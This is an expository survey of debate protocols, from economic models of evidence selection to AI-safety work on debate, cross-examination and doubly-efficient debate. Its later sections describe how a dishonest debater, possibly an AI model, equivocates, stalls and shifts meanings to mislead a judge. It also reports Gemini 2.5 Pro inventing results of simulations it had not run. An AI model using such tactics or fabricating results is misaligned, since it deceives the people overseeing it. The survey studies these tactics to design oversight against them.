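Heckett and Conitzer study two speakers with a large stock of evidence. In their main example, a politician wants to know whether minimum-wage increases have usually gone with higher or lower productivity. There are 40 relevant cases among 200 historical periods. Either 32 cases support "higher" and 8 support "lower", or the reverse, and the politician thinks both are equally likely. Two economists, one arguing for each side, know all the cases, but the politician has time to check only four from each economist.

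Both economists can always produce four cases, so the count is always tied. However, there are 35,960 ways to choose four cases from 32, but only 70 ways to choose four from 8. The politician can exploit this by asking for cases that meet a condition unrelated to wages, such as countries whose names have seven letters. The economist with more cases is more likely to be able to meet it.

Heckett and Conitzer's random ranking turns this into a general rule. Here the politician ranks every possible selection of four cases, so each economist should present the highest-ranked selection available. If the right side has $m$ selections available and the wrong side has $n$, the wrong side holds the top one with probability

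$$\frac{n}{m+n}=\frac{70}{35{,}960+70}\approx 0.2\%.$$

This is an average over all possible rankings, so at least one ranking does as well as the average or better. The same formula gives the error for shorter presentations.

| Cases shown by each economist | Selections for the right side | Selections for the wrong side | Chance that the wrong side wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 8 | 20% |
| 2 | 496 | 28 | 5.3% |
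| 3 | 4,960 | 56 | 1.1% |
| 4 | 35,960 | 70 | 0.2% |

Longer presentations help because they magnify the difference in how much evidence each side has. The correct side has only four times as many cases as the other side, but it can choose a set of four in more than 500 times as many ways.

The order of speaking makes no difference under a random ranking, because each economist has a best selection whatever the other presents. If the politician counts each ordering of the same four cases as a separate selection, both sides' totals grow by a factor of 24 and the error stays the same. But the error would roughly triple, to 0.6%, if an economist could fill the four places by citing some cases more than once, because the right side would then have 52,360 selections and the wrong side 330.

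*Highlighted subsets* give a more accurate rule when each economist knows what the other could present. The politician highlights a small random share of each economist's possible selections, about 0.45% in the example. A highlighted selection beats one that isn't highlighted. For every pair of highlighted selections, the politician picks a winner by coin toss and announces it in advance.

On average, the right side has about 162 highlighted selections and the wrong side has 0.3. Most of the time the wrong side has none and loses. If it has $y$ of them, each of the right side's highlighted selections beats them all with probability $2^{-y}$, so the chance that none of $x$ selections does so is

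$$(1-2^{-y})^x.$$

With $x=162$ and $y=2$, this is less than one in $10^{20}$. Heckett and Conitzer prove that the politician can identify the right side at least 99.99% of the time, even allowing for the rarer cases in which the wrong side gets many highlighted selections.

As the ratio $m/n$ grows, the error with highlighting falls faster than the reciprocal of any polynomial in that ratio, while the error with a random ranking falls only in proportion to $n/m$. Highlighting depends on the correct side knowing which of its selections beats everything the other side might present. When debaters do not know each other's options, no rule can do much better than a random ranking in general. Heckett and Conitzer show this by constructing a case where every rule has an error of at least $n/2m$.

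The best rule for the five branches needs one debater to hear the other first, but neither of these rules does. However, the minimum-wage example is more lopsided, with 32 cases against 8, than the hard five-branch combinations, which have three facts against two. If the cases split 21 to 19, a random ranking of four-case selections would favour the wrong economist 39% of the time.

### When one more argument becomes available

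Under a random ranking, an extra available argument helps whichever side has it, and it helps the weaker side more. If each economist shows one case, the right side wins 80% of the time. A 33rd case for the right side would raise this to 80.5%, while a ninth case for the wrong side would raise the wrong side's chance from 20% to 22%. If each shows four cases, the ninth case gives the wrong side 126 possible selections of four instead of 70, and its chance of winning rises from 0.19% to 0.35%.

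More generally, if both debaters know each other's options and the rule stays fixed, an extra option cannot hurt the debater who gets it because, as Heckett and Conitzer observe, the debater can ignore it.

Private information can reverse this. Suppose the wrong side can play only one of rock, paper and scissors, chosen at random, and the right side can play only the one that beats it. A listener who follows the usual rules of the game always picks the right side. If the right side can instead play any of the three, it can no longer work out the opponent's move from its own options, and under the same rule it wins only half the time, counting a tie as half a win. Heckett and Conitzer prove that even the best new rule would let the wrong side win at least one time in six.

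### Finding a perfect rule

The random constructions avoid a difficult search. Heckett and Conitzer prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a perfect rule exists, meaning one that always picks the right side. This holds whether or not the debaters know each other's options. Their proof turns a list of logical clauses into a debate. In some scenarios Alice deserves to win, and she can argue only "$p$ is true" or "$p$ is false" for one variable $p$. A perfect rule must make one of these a sure win, which amounts to choosing a value for $p$. In other scenarios Bob deserves to win and can point to any variable in one clause, while Alice can only assert values that would make parts of that clause false. Bob has a sure win only if the chosen values make the clause true. A perfect rule therefore exists exactly when some choice of values satisfies every clause.

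Checking a given rule takes only polynomial time in the size of its table of verdicts, but in the minimum-wage example that table would have about 65 million rows and as many columns. Heckett and Conitzer leave open how to describe such rules compactly and whether debaters would respond well to a compressed description.

The best table may also leave some verdicts to chance. In one of their examples, the wrong side wins 5% of the time under a rule that settles some cases by coin toss, and at least 5.6% of the time under any rule that doesn't. Glazer and Rubinstein proved in 2006 that a listener who hears a single speaker never gains by leaving verdicts to chance.

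### Whether the listener will keep to the rule

Glazer and Rubinstein, like Heckett and Conitzer, assume that the listener announces a rule and then follows it. The debaters choose their arguments with that rule in mind. Once they have spoken, the listener might work out what their choices reveal and prefer a different verdict from the one the rule gives. If the debaters expect the listener to abandon the rule, they will argue differently.

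In the five-branch case, the listener has no reason to break the rule. For example, if Alice cites branch 1 and Bob answers with branch 2, the rule favours Bob. Given how the debaters play, that exchange leaves five possible combinations, and Alice deserves to win in only one of them. Glazer and Rubinstein report that similar checks succeed for the other exchanges, so the rule is part of an equilibrium even when the listener is free to choose the winner at the end.

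But a listener who cannot commit may end up in a worse equilibrium. In one that Glazer and Rubinstein call particularly natural, Alice cites the lowest-numbered profitable branch, and Bob cites the next loss after it. The listener assumes that any branch a debater skipped went against that debater, and sides with whoever seems to be ahead, or with Alice in a tie. If only branches 1 and 2 made a profit, Alice cites 1 and Bob cites 3. The listener correctly infers that branch 2 made a profit, counts two profits to one loss, and wrongly sides with Alice. This equilibrium produces seven mistakes instead of three, so the announcement still helps the players coordinate on the better one.

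According to the 2006 paper, with a single speaker, a finite number of possible situations and a choice between accepting and rejecting, every optimal rule is part of some equilibrium. But the speaker may have to break ties in a particular way. In one example, a television producer wants a guest with strong views. Of the candidates, 20% are hawks, 20% are doves, 30% have no views and stay silent, and 30% are pretenders who can sound like either a hawk or a dove. The best rule is to invite anyone who sounds like a hawk or a dove. If the pretenders split evenly between the two, a candidate who sounds like a dove has a 4/7 chance of being one, and the producer would keep to the rule. If all the pretenders sound like doves, the chance falls to 2/5, and the producer would rather reject the candidate.

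Commitment can be essential when the listener has three options. Suppose a bank can offer a full loan, a half loan or nothing. Forty percent of applicants have no debts and should get a full loan, but they cannot prove they are debt-free. The other 60% have debts and should get a half loan, and they can show their debt records or stay silent. The bank gains 1 from the right loan and loses 1 from the wrong one. Its best rule that doesn't use chance is to give a half loan to anyone who shows debts and nothing to anyone who stays silent. Under this rule, only debt-free applicants stay silent, so the bank would then want to give them full loans. If applicants expected that, those with debts would stay silent too. Glazer and Rubinstein give an example with this structure.

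Economists have since looked for general conditions under which commitment is unnecessary. Ben‐Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms with Evidence*, identify a class of problems where this holds for any number of speakers who hold evidence. Hancart (2025), in *The (No) Value of Commitment*, proves that a listener gains nothing from commitment if the speaker has finitely many strategies and a slight change to the best rule changes the listener's best attainable payoff only slightly. In an example where commitment helps, a slight change to the rule makes one type of speaker switch messages, and the listener's payoff drops abruptly.

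Heckett and Conitzer leave the study of debates without commitment to future research. A random ranking looks fairly safe even without commitment, because a selection of high-ranked cases is evidence that the economist had many to choose from, as long as every case is equally likely to be available. A politician who later found the lower-ranked cases more moving might still be tempted to ignore the ranking. Developers could prevent this by having software apply the ranking.

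Even a listener who keeps every promise can respond only to what the debaters say. Suppose Alice chooses left or right, and then Bob chooses left or right. If both go left, the listener cannot tell whether Bob planned to go left regardless or to copy Alice. A table that lists complete plans could give these two plans different verdicts, but no listener could apply such a table. The error bounds for highlighted subsets and random rankings allow any table, so they do not automatically carry over to debates with several rounds.

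## Debates in which each argument reveals one fact

Debates with several rounds are easier to analyse if each argument does nothing but reveal one true fact. Kovařík and Carey call this a feature debate. Their judge starts with a set of probabilities and updates them by Bayes' rule, whereas Heckett and Conitzer's politician announces a table of verdicts. The order and repetition of arguments do not affect the Bayesian judge, but a debater can still gain by speaking last or by using up the other side's turns.

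### How a feature debate works

A world in this model is an endless list of features, $w=(w_1,w_2,\ldots)$, each a number between 0 and 1. A question asks for the value of some function $f(w)$, also between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no question, $f(w)$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Both debaters see every feature. The judge sees none at first, but knows how likely each possible world is.

The debaters choose their answers, $a_1$ and $a_2$, at the same time. A random draw decides who speaks first, and they then take turns until each has revealed $N$ features. If $S$ is the set of revealed features, the judge's final belief is the average of $f$ over all the worlds that fit them, weighted by probability:

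$$b(S)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,f \mid \text{the values of the features in } S\,].$$

The first debater's payoff is $|b-a_2|-|b-a_1|$, and the second debater's is the negative of this. Each debater therefore wants their own answer to be close to the judge's final belief $b$ and the other answer to be far from it. The answer closer to $b$ wins, and the debate error is the winning answer's distance from the true value of $f$.

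Both debaters in this game are free to give the correct answer, but they gain by giving it only if the judge ends up believing it.

### Why order and repetition do not affect the judge

Suppose the judge learns fact $A$ and then fact $B$. The judge first rules out every world in which $A$ is false, then every remaining world in which $B$ is false. This leaves $A\cap B$, the worlds where both are true. Learning the facts in the opposite order leaves the same worlds, and hearing $A$ again rules out nothing, because $A\cap A=A$. The final belief depends only on the set $S$, so the verdict passes the reordering and repetition tests. It also passes the addition test for irrelevant facts, because a fact unrelated to the question and to all the other facts does not change the belief.

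This works because Kovařík and Carey assume that the judge takes each fact at face value and ignores the debaters' reasons for revealing it. A judge who considered those reasons could learn something from the order of the facts, as Glazer and Rubinstein's listener did, and even from a repeated fact, which suggests that the speaker had nothing better to add.

### What a wasted turn costs

Repeating an argument can lose a debater the debate even if it doesn't change the judge's belief, because it uses up a turn. Suppose the question is whether all three of a company's invoices are genuine. They are, but the judge thinks each has an independent 1/2 chance of being forged. Alice argues that all three are genuine and has three turns. If she shows one invoice per turn, the judge's belief in her claim rises from 1/8 to 1 whatever Bob does. If she repeats herself once, she can show only two, and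 the belief may stop at 1/2.

The rules ban repeats, but a debater can always pass by revealing something irrelevant. Bob, for example, can use his turns to reveal facts about the weather. So as long as irrelevant facts don't run out, lifting the ban on repeats doesn't change who can win, unlike in the one-turn ledger game.

If the answer depends on at most $N$ features, either debater can reveal all of them alone, and the judge will reach the correct answer. Speaking order, permission to repeat and extra turns then make no difference under best play, so the game passes all three strategic tests.

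Kovařík and Carey prove that if the answer depends on $N+1$ features and the debate is one turn too short to reveal them all, the debate error can be 1, the largest possible, in the worst world. They also prove that for some questions the error averages 1/2 over all worlds.

### Adding up independent evidence

Many decisions involve weighing pros and cons that have little to do with each other. To model this, suppose the judge wants to know how likely it is that a company's accounts are in order, given all the clues. The clues are independent in the sense that, if the judge already knew whether the accounts were in order, one clue would say nothing about the next. Let $X=1$ if the accounts are in order and $X=0$ if they are not. The strength of clue $j$ is

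$$e_j=\log_2\frac{P(w_j\mid X=1)}{P(w_j\mid X=0)}.$$

A clue of strength 1 doubles the odds that the accounts are in order, and a clue of strength −1 halves them. To apply Bayes' rule, the judge starts from the base-2 logarithm of the initial odds and adds the strength of each clue.

Each debater does best by revealing their own $N$ strongest clues, whatever the other reveals. Suppose the judge starts at even odds and Alice and Bob have four turns each. Bob's clues count against the accounts, so the judge subtracts their strengths.

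| Round | Alice's clue | Bob's clue | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

A final total of 4 means odds of 16 to 1, or a 94% chance that the accounts are in order. The total would be the same if Bob spoke first, or if Alice made all four of her arguments before he began, so speaking last gives no advantage in this kind of debate.

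The judge can also stop early if both debaters present their clues from strongest to weakest, because no later clue can be stronger than the last one from the same side. After $n$ of the $N$ rounds, a debater whose latest clue had strength $s$ can add at most $(N-n)s$. Suppose Alice answered 100% and Bob answered 0%, so she wins if the final total is above zero. After one round, Bob could still add as much as 9, which is more than her lead of 2. After two rounds, he can add at most 2 and her lead is 4, so the judge can stop without changing the winner.

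Kovařík and Carey have to assume that the strongest clues come first, because the order makes no difference to the debaters in a debate of fixed length. If Bob had clues of strength 6 and 5 but opened with two of strength 1, the judge would stop after two rounds with Alice ahead by 6, even though Bob would have won by 3 had the debate continued. But if the judge announces the stopping rule, Bob has a good reason to lead with his best clues, since the rule can then never cut him off in a debate he would have won.

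Stopping early preserves the result of the planned debate, but that result may be wrong. Suppose Bob has twelve clues of strength 1/2 in addition to his clues in the table. All the evidence now totals −2, so the correct answer is 20%, but after four rounds the judge believes 94%. Bob needs nine more rounds to pull ahead. Giving both sides more turns can therefore change who wins, so the debate fails the addition test for strategies.

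A judge who knows that at most $K$ clues matter can bound the error in the final total. At most $K-2N$ of these clues remain unheard, and none is stronger than the stronger of the two final clues. In the example, twelve unheard clues of strength at most 1 could move the total from 4 to anywhere between −8 and 16. This range is too wide to settle the question, but weaker final clues would have narrowed it.

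Kovařík and Carey prove a better guarantee for questions where some features matter much less than others. Feature $i$ can change the answer by at most $L/2^i$, and each argument reveals one binary digit of one feature. If each debater has $N$ turns, the judge's error is at most $L/2^{\lfloor\sqrt N\rfloor}$. For $L=1$, 25 turns each are enough to reduce the error to at most 1/32. Either debater can guarantee this bound alone, so the other cannot prevent it with filler or by speaking last.

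### When one side needs many arguments

The invoices are a harder case than the clues because each one matters only if all the others are genuine. With 100 genuine invoices and ten turns, Alice can raise the judge's belief only from $2^{-100}$ to $2^{-90}$. If one invoice were forged, Bob could settle the question in a single turn. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair. Both debaters can foresee what the judge will believe, so the best answer for each is close to 0, and they may agree on it without dispute.

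Giving both sides the same number of turns does not help, because they need different numbers of arguments. More turns would help only if there were enough for Alice to show most of the invoices.

### When each new fact reverses the verdict

Suppose some money started in a company's north account, and the company then ordered three transfers. Each transfer that went through moved the money to the other account. Whether the money is now in the south account is an exclusive-or question, because it is there only if an odd number of transfers went through. All three did, so Alice correctly says the money is in the south account, while Bob says it is in the north account.

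If the judge thinks each transfer had an even chance of going through, the judge's belief stays at 50% until the debaters have revealed all three, because a missing transfer is as likely to reverse the answer as to leave it unchanged. With two turns each, either debater can keep one transfer hidden. The judge's best answer is then 1/2, which is always wrong by 1/2.

Now suppose the judge thinks each transfer had only a 10% chance of going through. If $m$ transfers remain hidden, the chance that an odd number of them went through is $(1-0.8^m)/2$. The judge's belief then swings back and forth.

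| Transfers revealed | Belief that the money is in the south account |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| One | 82% |
| Two | 10% |
| Three | 100% |

With two turns each, the last speaker decides the judge's final belief. If Bob speaks last, he can make sure the judge has heard about exactly two transfers, and the belief ends at 10%. If Alice speaks last, she can make it end at 82%. As in the ledger game, the speaking order matters because it determines which facts the judge hears. With a third turn each, Alice can reveal all the transfers herself, and the belief ends at 100% whoever speaks last.

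A judge with these probabilities would expect all three transfers to go through only once in a thousand cases. Such large swings are rare if the probabilities are right, but a judge who wrongly believes that transfers usually fail could see large swings all the time.

Swapping the speaking order can reveal the problem. If best play leads to a final belief of $\ell$ in one order and $h$ in the other, and chance decides who speaks first, any answer between $\ell$ and $h$ is a best choice for both debaters. At least one of those answers is wrong by at least $(h-\ell)/2$. In the transfer example, answers from 10% to 82% are equally good for the debaters, so the winning answer may be 90 percentage points from the truth. Kovařík and Carey conclude that if reversing the order changes the payoffs significantly, the debate is probably far from finding the truth.

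However, the judge can be wrong even when the order of the arguments makes little difference. In the debate over 100 invoices, the judge's answer ends up close to 0 in either order, although the correct answer is 1.

### Stalling with true and relevant facts

Bob can also use up Alice's turns by raising objections that she has to answer. Suppose the accounts are valid only if the auditor had a licence when he signed them. The judge thinks there is a 1% chance that the licence had expired and, separately, a 1% chance that the auditor held a temporary permit that would have been enough. In fact both are true. When Bob reveals that the licence had expired, the judge's belief that the accounts are valid falls to 1% at most. Alice has to use a turn to reveal the permit, which returns the judge's belief to roughly its earlier level.

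Kovařík and Carey build such distractions by multiplying the original function $f$ by a second one, which is 0 if the problem exists without its remedy and 1 otherwise. In a worse version, the remedy has several parts, all of them necessary. If proving that the permit was valid takes five documents, Alice needs five turns to answer Bob's one argument. If each has ten turns, Bob could win by raising three such objections, because Alice would need fifteen turns to answer them.

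The judge can't filter out these objections as irrelevant, because each would be decisive if Alice had no answer. Irrelevant filler, by contrast, uses up only the speaker's own turns. To be sure of winning against distractions, Alice needs enough turns to cover the facts that support her original case, every objection Bob could raise, and every part of her answers.

### Can the rules keep debaters from lying?

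The model allows only true statements. Kovařík and Carey justify this restriction by letting the judge check one feature per debate. If Bob lies about a ledger, Alice can point out the lie, and the judge can check the ledger and penalise him. One check is enough if a single proven lie loses the debate.

This depends on Alice knowing which statement is false. If she only suspects a lie and picks the wrong statement, she uses up the check, and Bob's other claims go unexamined. She also needs a chance to object after his last argument. Otherwise the debater who speaks last can lie safely, and speaking order would matter even for independent evidence.

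Without such a constraint, a debate may tell the judge nothing. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) gives a proof that if debaters can present evidence however they like, a competitive debate leaves the judge as likely to be wrong as before it started. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium.

True statements can also mislead a judge who ignores how the debaters selected them. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) gives an example in which a fifth of all observations equal 9 and the rest equal 4, so the average is 5. One advocate wants the judge's estimate to be high and shows only nines, while the other shows only fours. If they show equally many observations, the average of what the judge sees is 6.5.

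Cao and Sun's remedy is to assign a weight to every observation before anyone knows its value. An advocate who withholds an observation loses that weight and cannot transfer it to another observation. With many observations and equal total weight for each side, the first advocate uses about a fifth of their allotted weight and the second about four-fifths, and the displayed average returns to 5. Each observation can appear only once, so advocates gain nothing by repeating it. But the designer must list the possible evidence in advance, which can rarely be done in an open-ended debate.

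In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) found that competition between parties with verifiable information is not generally enough to inform an unsophisticated decision-maker, though it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In a feature debate, the debaters' interests are completely opposed, but the judge still reaches the wrong conclusion when there are too few turns.

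People seem to be less naive about selection than Kovařík and Carey's judge, but they still underestimate it. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026), participants judged up to one or three pieces of true evidence that a sender had picked from a pool of as many as 50. They were more sceptical when the pool was larger, but their guesses were too favourable to the sender in every version of the experiment.

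### Can a judge update this well?

Some AI models can now do the calculations if they have all the probabilities. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked models to work out which of eight invented classes a protein belonged to, based on up to six experimental results. The prompt included the starting probabilities and a full statistical description of the classes and experiments. Models performed poorly when they had to answer without reasoning first, but came close to the exact answer when they could reason. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up the results of simulations it had not run. Once it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct probabilities.

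A judge in an ordinary debate also has to supply those probabilities, such as how often auditors sign false accounts. When the evidence is in words, its order may affect the judge's conclusion. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) and *Elicitation Matters* (2026), for example, language models' conclusions depended on the order of the evidence.

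Filbry and colleagues also found that models often contradicted themselves when asked about related probabilities in separate conversations, but did so much less within a single conversation. A designer who asks a model judge for its opinion after each argument should therefore ask all the questions in one conversation. Otherwise, some of the changes in the judge's opinion may come from how it was questioned rather than from the debate.

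A judge who does the arithmetic correctly can still fail the repetition test by mistaking one fact for several. Suppose Alice says that the auditor approved the accounts, that he signed the report, and that his signature is on file. If all three statements describe one event with a strength of 2, together they should multiply the odds by 4. A judge who treats them as independent facts, each with a strength of 2, multiplies the odds by 64.

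If the judge starts with a wrong probability, its belief still depends only on the set of facts. The verdict therefore passes the same tests as before, but it may be consistently wrong.

Kovařík and Carey's debaters also cannot make broad claims and then defend them. Kovařík and Carey consider allowing this an especially promising addition. If Bob had to say where the money was after each transfer, he and Alice would agree about the starting account and disagree about the final one, so there would have to be a first transfer they disagreed about. The judge would need to check only that transfer.

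## Cross-examination, and judges who read only part of the transcript

When two debaters disagree about where money ended up after three transfers, the judge can go through the transfers in order and find the first one they dispute. With a million transfers, the debaters need a faster way to reach the disputed one, and the judge will see almost none of the others. A dishonest debater can exploit this by giving whatever answer suits the part the judge is looking at.

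### Halving a long calculation

Suppose a company made 1,048,576 transfers between its accounts last year, and everyone agrees on the opening balances. Alice states the year-end balances, and Bob says they are wrong. Alice must then state the balances after half of the transfers. If her year-end balances are wrong, then in at least one half the transfers don't lead from the starting balances to the ending balances she stated, and Bob picks such a half. Alice states the balances at its midpoint, and they repeat the process until a single transfer remains, after 20 halvings. The judge checks whether that transfer turns the balances before it into the balances after it.

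If Alice is right, she can give the true balances every time, and Bob will end up at a correct transfer whichever halves he picks. If she is wrong, Bob can always pick a half that contains a mistake. The route therefore doesn't affect who has a winning strategy, although Bob can still pick the wrong half and lose a debate he should win. Irving and colleagues describe the same method for counting the primes up to a large number, where the judge finally checks whether one number is prime.

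They also worked out how hard a question such a debate can settle. They replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm $H$, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question $q$. Alice and Bob take turns to choose moves $x_0, x_1, x_2$ and so on, and $H=1$ means that the judge sides with Alice. She has a winning strategy exactly when

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots)=1.$$

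In words, she has an opening move such that, whatever Bob replies, she has another move, and so on until the judge sides with her. With no moves, the judge can settle only the problems it can solve alone. With one move by Alice, it can settle the problems in NP, where a proposed solution is easy to check. Each further move takes the debate one level up the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory, even if it needs exponential time.

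The proof is short because complexity theorists had already shown that every PSPACE problem has this form. Debates of this kind also cannot solve problems outside PSPACE, because a computer can find the winner by searching through all possible debates one at a time, with only enough memory to hold one transcript. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy, since no real debater could solve every PSPACE problem.

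### Fitting the answer to the question

Halving works if Alice's statements have fixed meanings. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes debates between people whose statements often did not. They argued over physics puzzles, such as how the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. In free-form debates, the dishonest debater could dodge questions or pretend not to understand them, and debaters tended to repeat slightly different versions of their most persuasive points. The team then limited debaters to examining one claim at a time, with at most 250 characters per argument. This revealed that the dishonest debater could also use words with more than one meaning.

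In one of their examples, the dishonest debater, whom we can call Alice, says there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She argues that there are three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10".

| Meaning of "between 5 and 10" | Primes in the range | Mistake in Alice's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Includes 5 | 5 and 7 | The two ranges overlap, so she counts 5 twice |
| Starts after 5 | 7 | There is one prime in the range, and she said two |

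If Bob says there is only one prime between 5 and 10, Alice replies that she meant to include 5. If he says that her ranges overlap, she replies that the second one starts after 5. Each reply is reasonable on its own, and a judge who sees only the final exchange cannot tell that she would have answered the other objection by saying the opposite. The liar in the MNIST experiment had a similar advantage when it did not have to name a digit in advance.

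In a case this small, Bob can ask Alice what she means before he decides what to attack. This stops working when what she is describing is too big for the judge to read. Suppose the company has so many accounts that Alice can only describe the balances in general terms. At the first midpoint, Bob's questions still work. Only one set of balances follows from the opening ones, and only one set leads to her year-end figures. The two sets must differ somewhere, so he asks about an account where they differ and attacks whichever half her answer makes false.

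But after another halving or two, Alice has given only vague descriptions of the start, middle and end of the disputed period. An enormous number of possible midpoint balances may fit the first half, and as many others the second, even if none fits both. Whichever half Bob attacks, Alice can interpret her description of the midpoint in a way that fits it. Barnes and colleagues conclude that he can't locate the mistake with any reasonable number of questions.

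### Questioning an earlier copy

Barnes and colleagues propose cross-examination as a remedy. Whenever Alice makes a statement, the system saves a copy of her as she was at that moment. Bob can later ask the copy what she meant. The copy hasn't seen the rest of the debate, so it doesn't know which part of the argument he is attacking. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that developers can do this with a language model by removing other messages in the debate from its input.

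Let $h$ be the transcript up to Alice's statement, $g$ everything that came later, and $q$ Bob's question. Without cross-examination, Alice's answer can depend on all three. The copy's answer can depend only on $h$ and $q$, so reordering or removing the exchanges in $g$ would not change it. If the copy answers at random, the probability of each answer would stay the same.

In the primes example, Bob asks the copy to define "between 5 and 10" using the signs <, > and =. If it answers that the range starts after 5, Bob attacks the claim that the range contains two primes, which the judge can check by looking at the numbers from 6 to 10. If it includes 5, Bob attacks the addition instead. He can ask the copy the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge, so if Alice's answers vary, he can show one that contradicts what she says now. The rules tell the judge to assume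 that at least one debater is completely honest, so a debater who is clearly shown to have lied should lose.

One dishonest debater used the same tactic in the physics debates, arguing that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more, but the total displacement of ice and air need not rise, so the water need not spill. If the term includes the air, the first step is wrong, because the air escapes instead of sinking. Bob can find out which step to attack by asking an earlier copy of the debater which meaning it intended. This takes up the judge's time only if Bob quotes the answer.

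Human debaters cannot copy themselves, so Barnes and colleagues suggest a substitute. If Bob asks Alice about an earlier round and gets an answer he didn't expect, she commits to it and they replay the debate from that round. This relies on good faith, since a losing debater could keep sending the debate back to earlier rounds.

In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. This works because the copies in effect commit Alice to the whole calculation at the start, even though nobody writes it out. Bob is as capable as Alice and can predict what the copy would say about any part of the calculation, so he can find the mistake by halving as before. If Alice changes a figure when he reaches it, he asks the original copy for that figure and shows the judge the mismatch.

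### Problems with copies and repeated questions

A copy can also refuse to commit. If Bob asks whether some claim is true and the copy says the question makes no sense, he can quote that answer when Alice later relies on the claim. Barnes and colleagues hope this option makes evasion useless, but they don't rule out a mixture of evasion and inconsistency that would defeat the rules.

Honest copies might also disagree. A commenter on Barnes and colleagues' post considered a version in which a debater loses as soon as two of its copies answer a yes-or-no question differently. An opponent could then ask a question so obscure and irrelevant that two honest copies might well give different answers.

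Another difficulty is that a liar's copies must agree with one another without being predictable to the opponent, who may be a copy of the same model. Barnes and colleagues think the resulting game has no equilibrium. They compare it to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where teammates cannot coordinate in secret and lose if they play different moves. A team that always plays rock loses to paper. If teammates choose at random instead, they will sometimes differ and lose. Their other wins and losses cancel out when averaged over the three moves that both opponents could play together, so at least one of those moves beats the random team more often than it loses. Every plan therefore has a reply that beats it on average, and no pair of plans is stable.

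Repetition can also stop a debate from ending. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe rules under which a random draw decides who picks the next claim to examine. Whenever the liar gets to pick, it can ask the same question again, so the debate never reaches a claim simple enough for the judge. They propose deducting a small part of a debater's score for picking. If neither debater accepts the deduction, the debate ends, and if both do, one of them is chosen at random to pick. Repetition then carries a penalty, as it does in Giles's game, so a debater has no reason to repeat a question that gains it nothing.

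### When each step is a matter of opinion

The PSPACE and NEXP results put no limit on the debaters' computing power, so an honest debater might need to search through every possible solution to win, which no real model could do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed "doubly efficient" protocols, in which arguing honestly takes little more work than solving the problem and the number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the calculation. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

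When each step has a definite answer, Alice writes out the whole calculation, Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. For a calculation with $T$ steps, each honest debater needs time proportional to about $T\log T$.

Many steps instead depend on human opinion, and people disagree. Alice could then lie by picking the answers that suit her. Suppose a calculation asks 100 questions, and a randomly chosen person would say yes to each with probability 1/2. If Alice reports 100 yeses, no single answer looks suspicious, but the chance of 100 yeses is less than one in $10^{30}$. Irving and colleagues pointed out this weakness in 2018 but did not solve it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution lets Alice choose the probabilities but not the outcomes. Each step $t$ goes as follows.

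1. Alice states her estimate $\hat p_t$ of the probability that the answer is yes, given the earlier answers.
2. Each debater asks a separate copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. The sum of the two numbers, without its whole-number part, is $z_t$.
3. The answer is yes if $z_t\le \hat p_t$, and no otherwise.
4. Bob either lets the debate continue or challenges Alice's estimate.

For example, if the two numbers are 0.7 and 0.6, their sum is 1.3 and $z_t$ is 0.3. If the estimate is 0.75, the answer is yes. As long as one of the two numbers is random and independent of the other, $z_t$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a dishonest debater can't influence it.

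If Bob challenges an estimate, the judge asks a sample of people that one question. Bob wins if the share who say yes is far enough from $\hat p_t$, and otherwise Alice wins. If he never challenges, the answer at the last step decides the debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and estimates that 3/4 of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob challenges that estimate, the judge asks people only about that study.

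Small errors in many estimates could still add up to a wrong result. The protocol therefore needs a Lipschitz condition, which limits how much the result can change when the probabilities change slightly. Let $M$ be the instructions for the calculation, $x$ the question under debate, and $O(z)$ a random person's answer to question $z$. Let $O'$ be any other source of answers. The condition is that, for every $x$,

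$$\bigl|P[M^{O}(x)=1]-P[M^{O'}(x)=1]\bigr| < K\,\max_z\bigl|P[O(z)=1]-P[O'(z)=1]\bigr|.$$

If $K$ is small, slightly wrong estimates can change the result only slightly. An average of many people's answers is stable in this way, because raising everyone's chance of saying yes by one percentage point raises the expected share of yeses by one point. But small errors can easily change whether an odd number of people would say yes. If there are 100 people and each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, the result is right only 57% of the time.

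The judge's sample size does not depend on $T$, but it grows with $K^2$, and the constants in the proof are large. The judge needs $192d^2\ln 100$ answers, where $d$ is $150K$ rounded up. Even if $K=1$, this is about 20 million answers to a single question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the theorem with the proof assistant Lean, using a slightly different algorithm and different constants.

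If the calculation would end in yes with probability above 2/3, an honest Alice wins at least 60% of the time, and if the probability is below 1/3, an honest Bob wins that often. Developers can improve these odds by running the whole debate repeatedly and taking a majority vote. With 101 independent debates, the vote would be right about 98% of the time.

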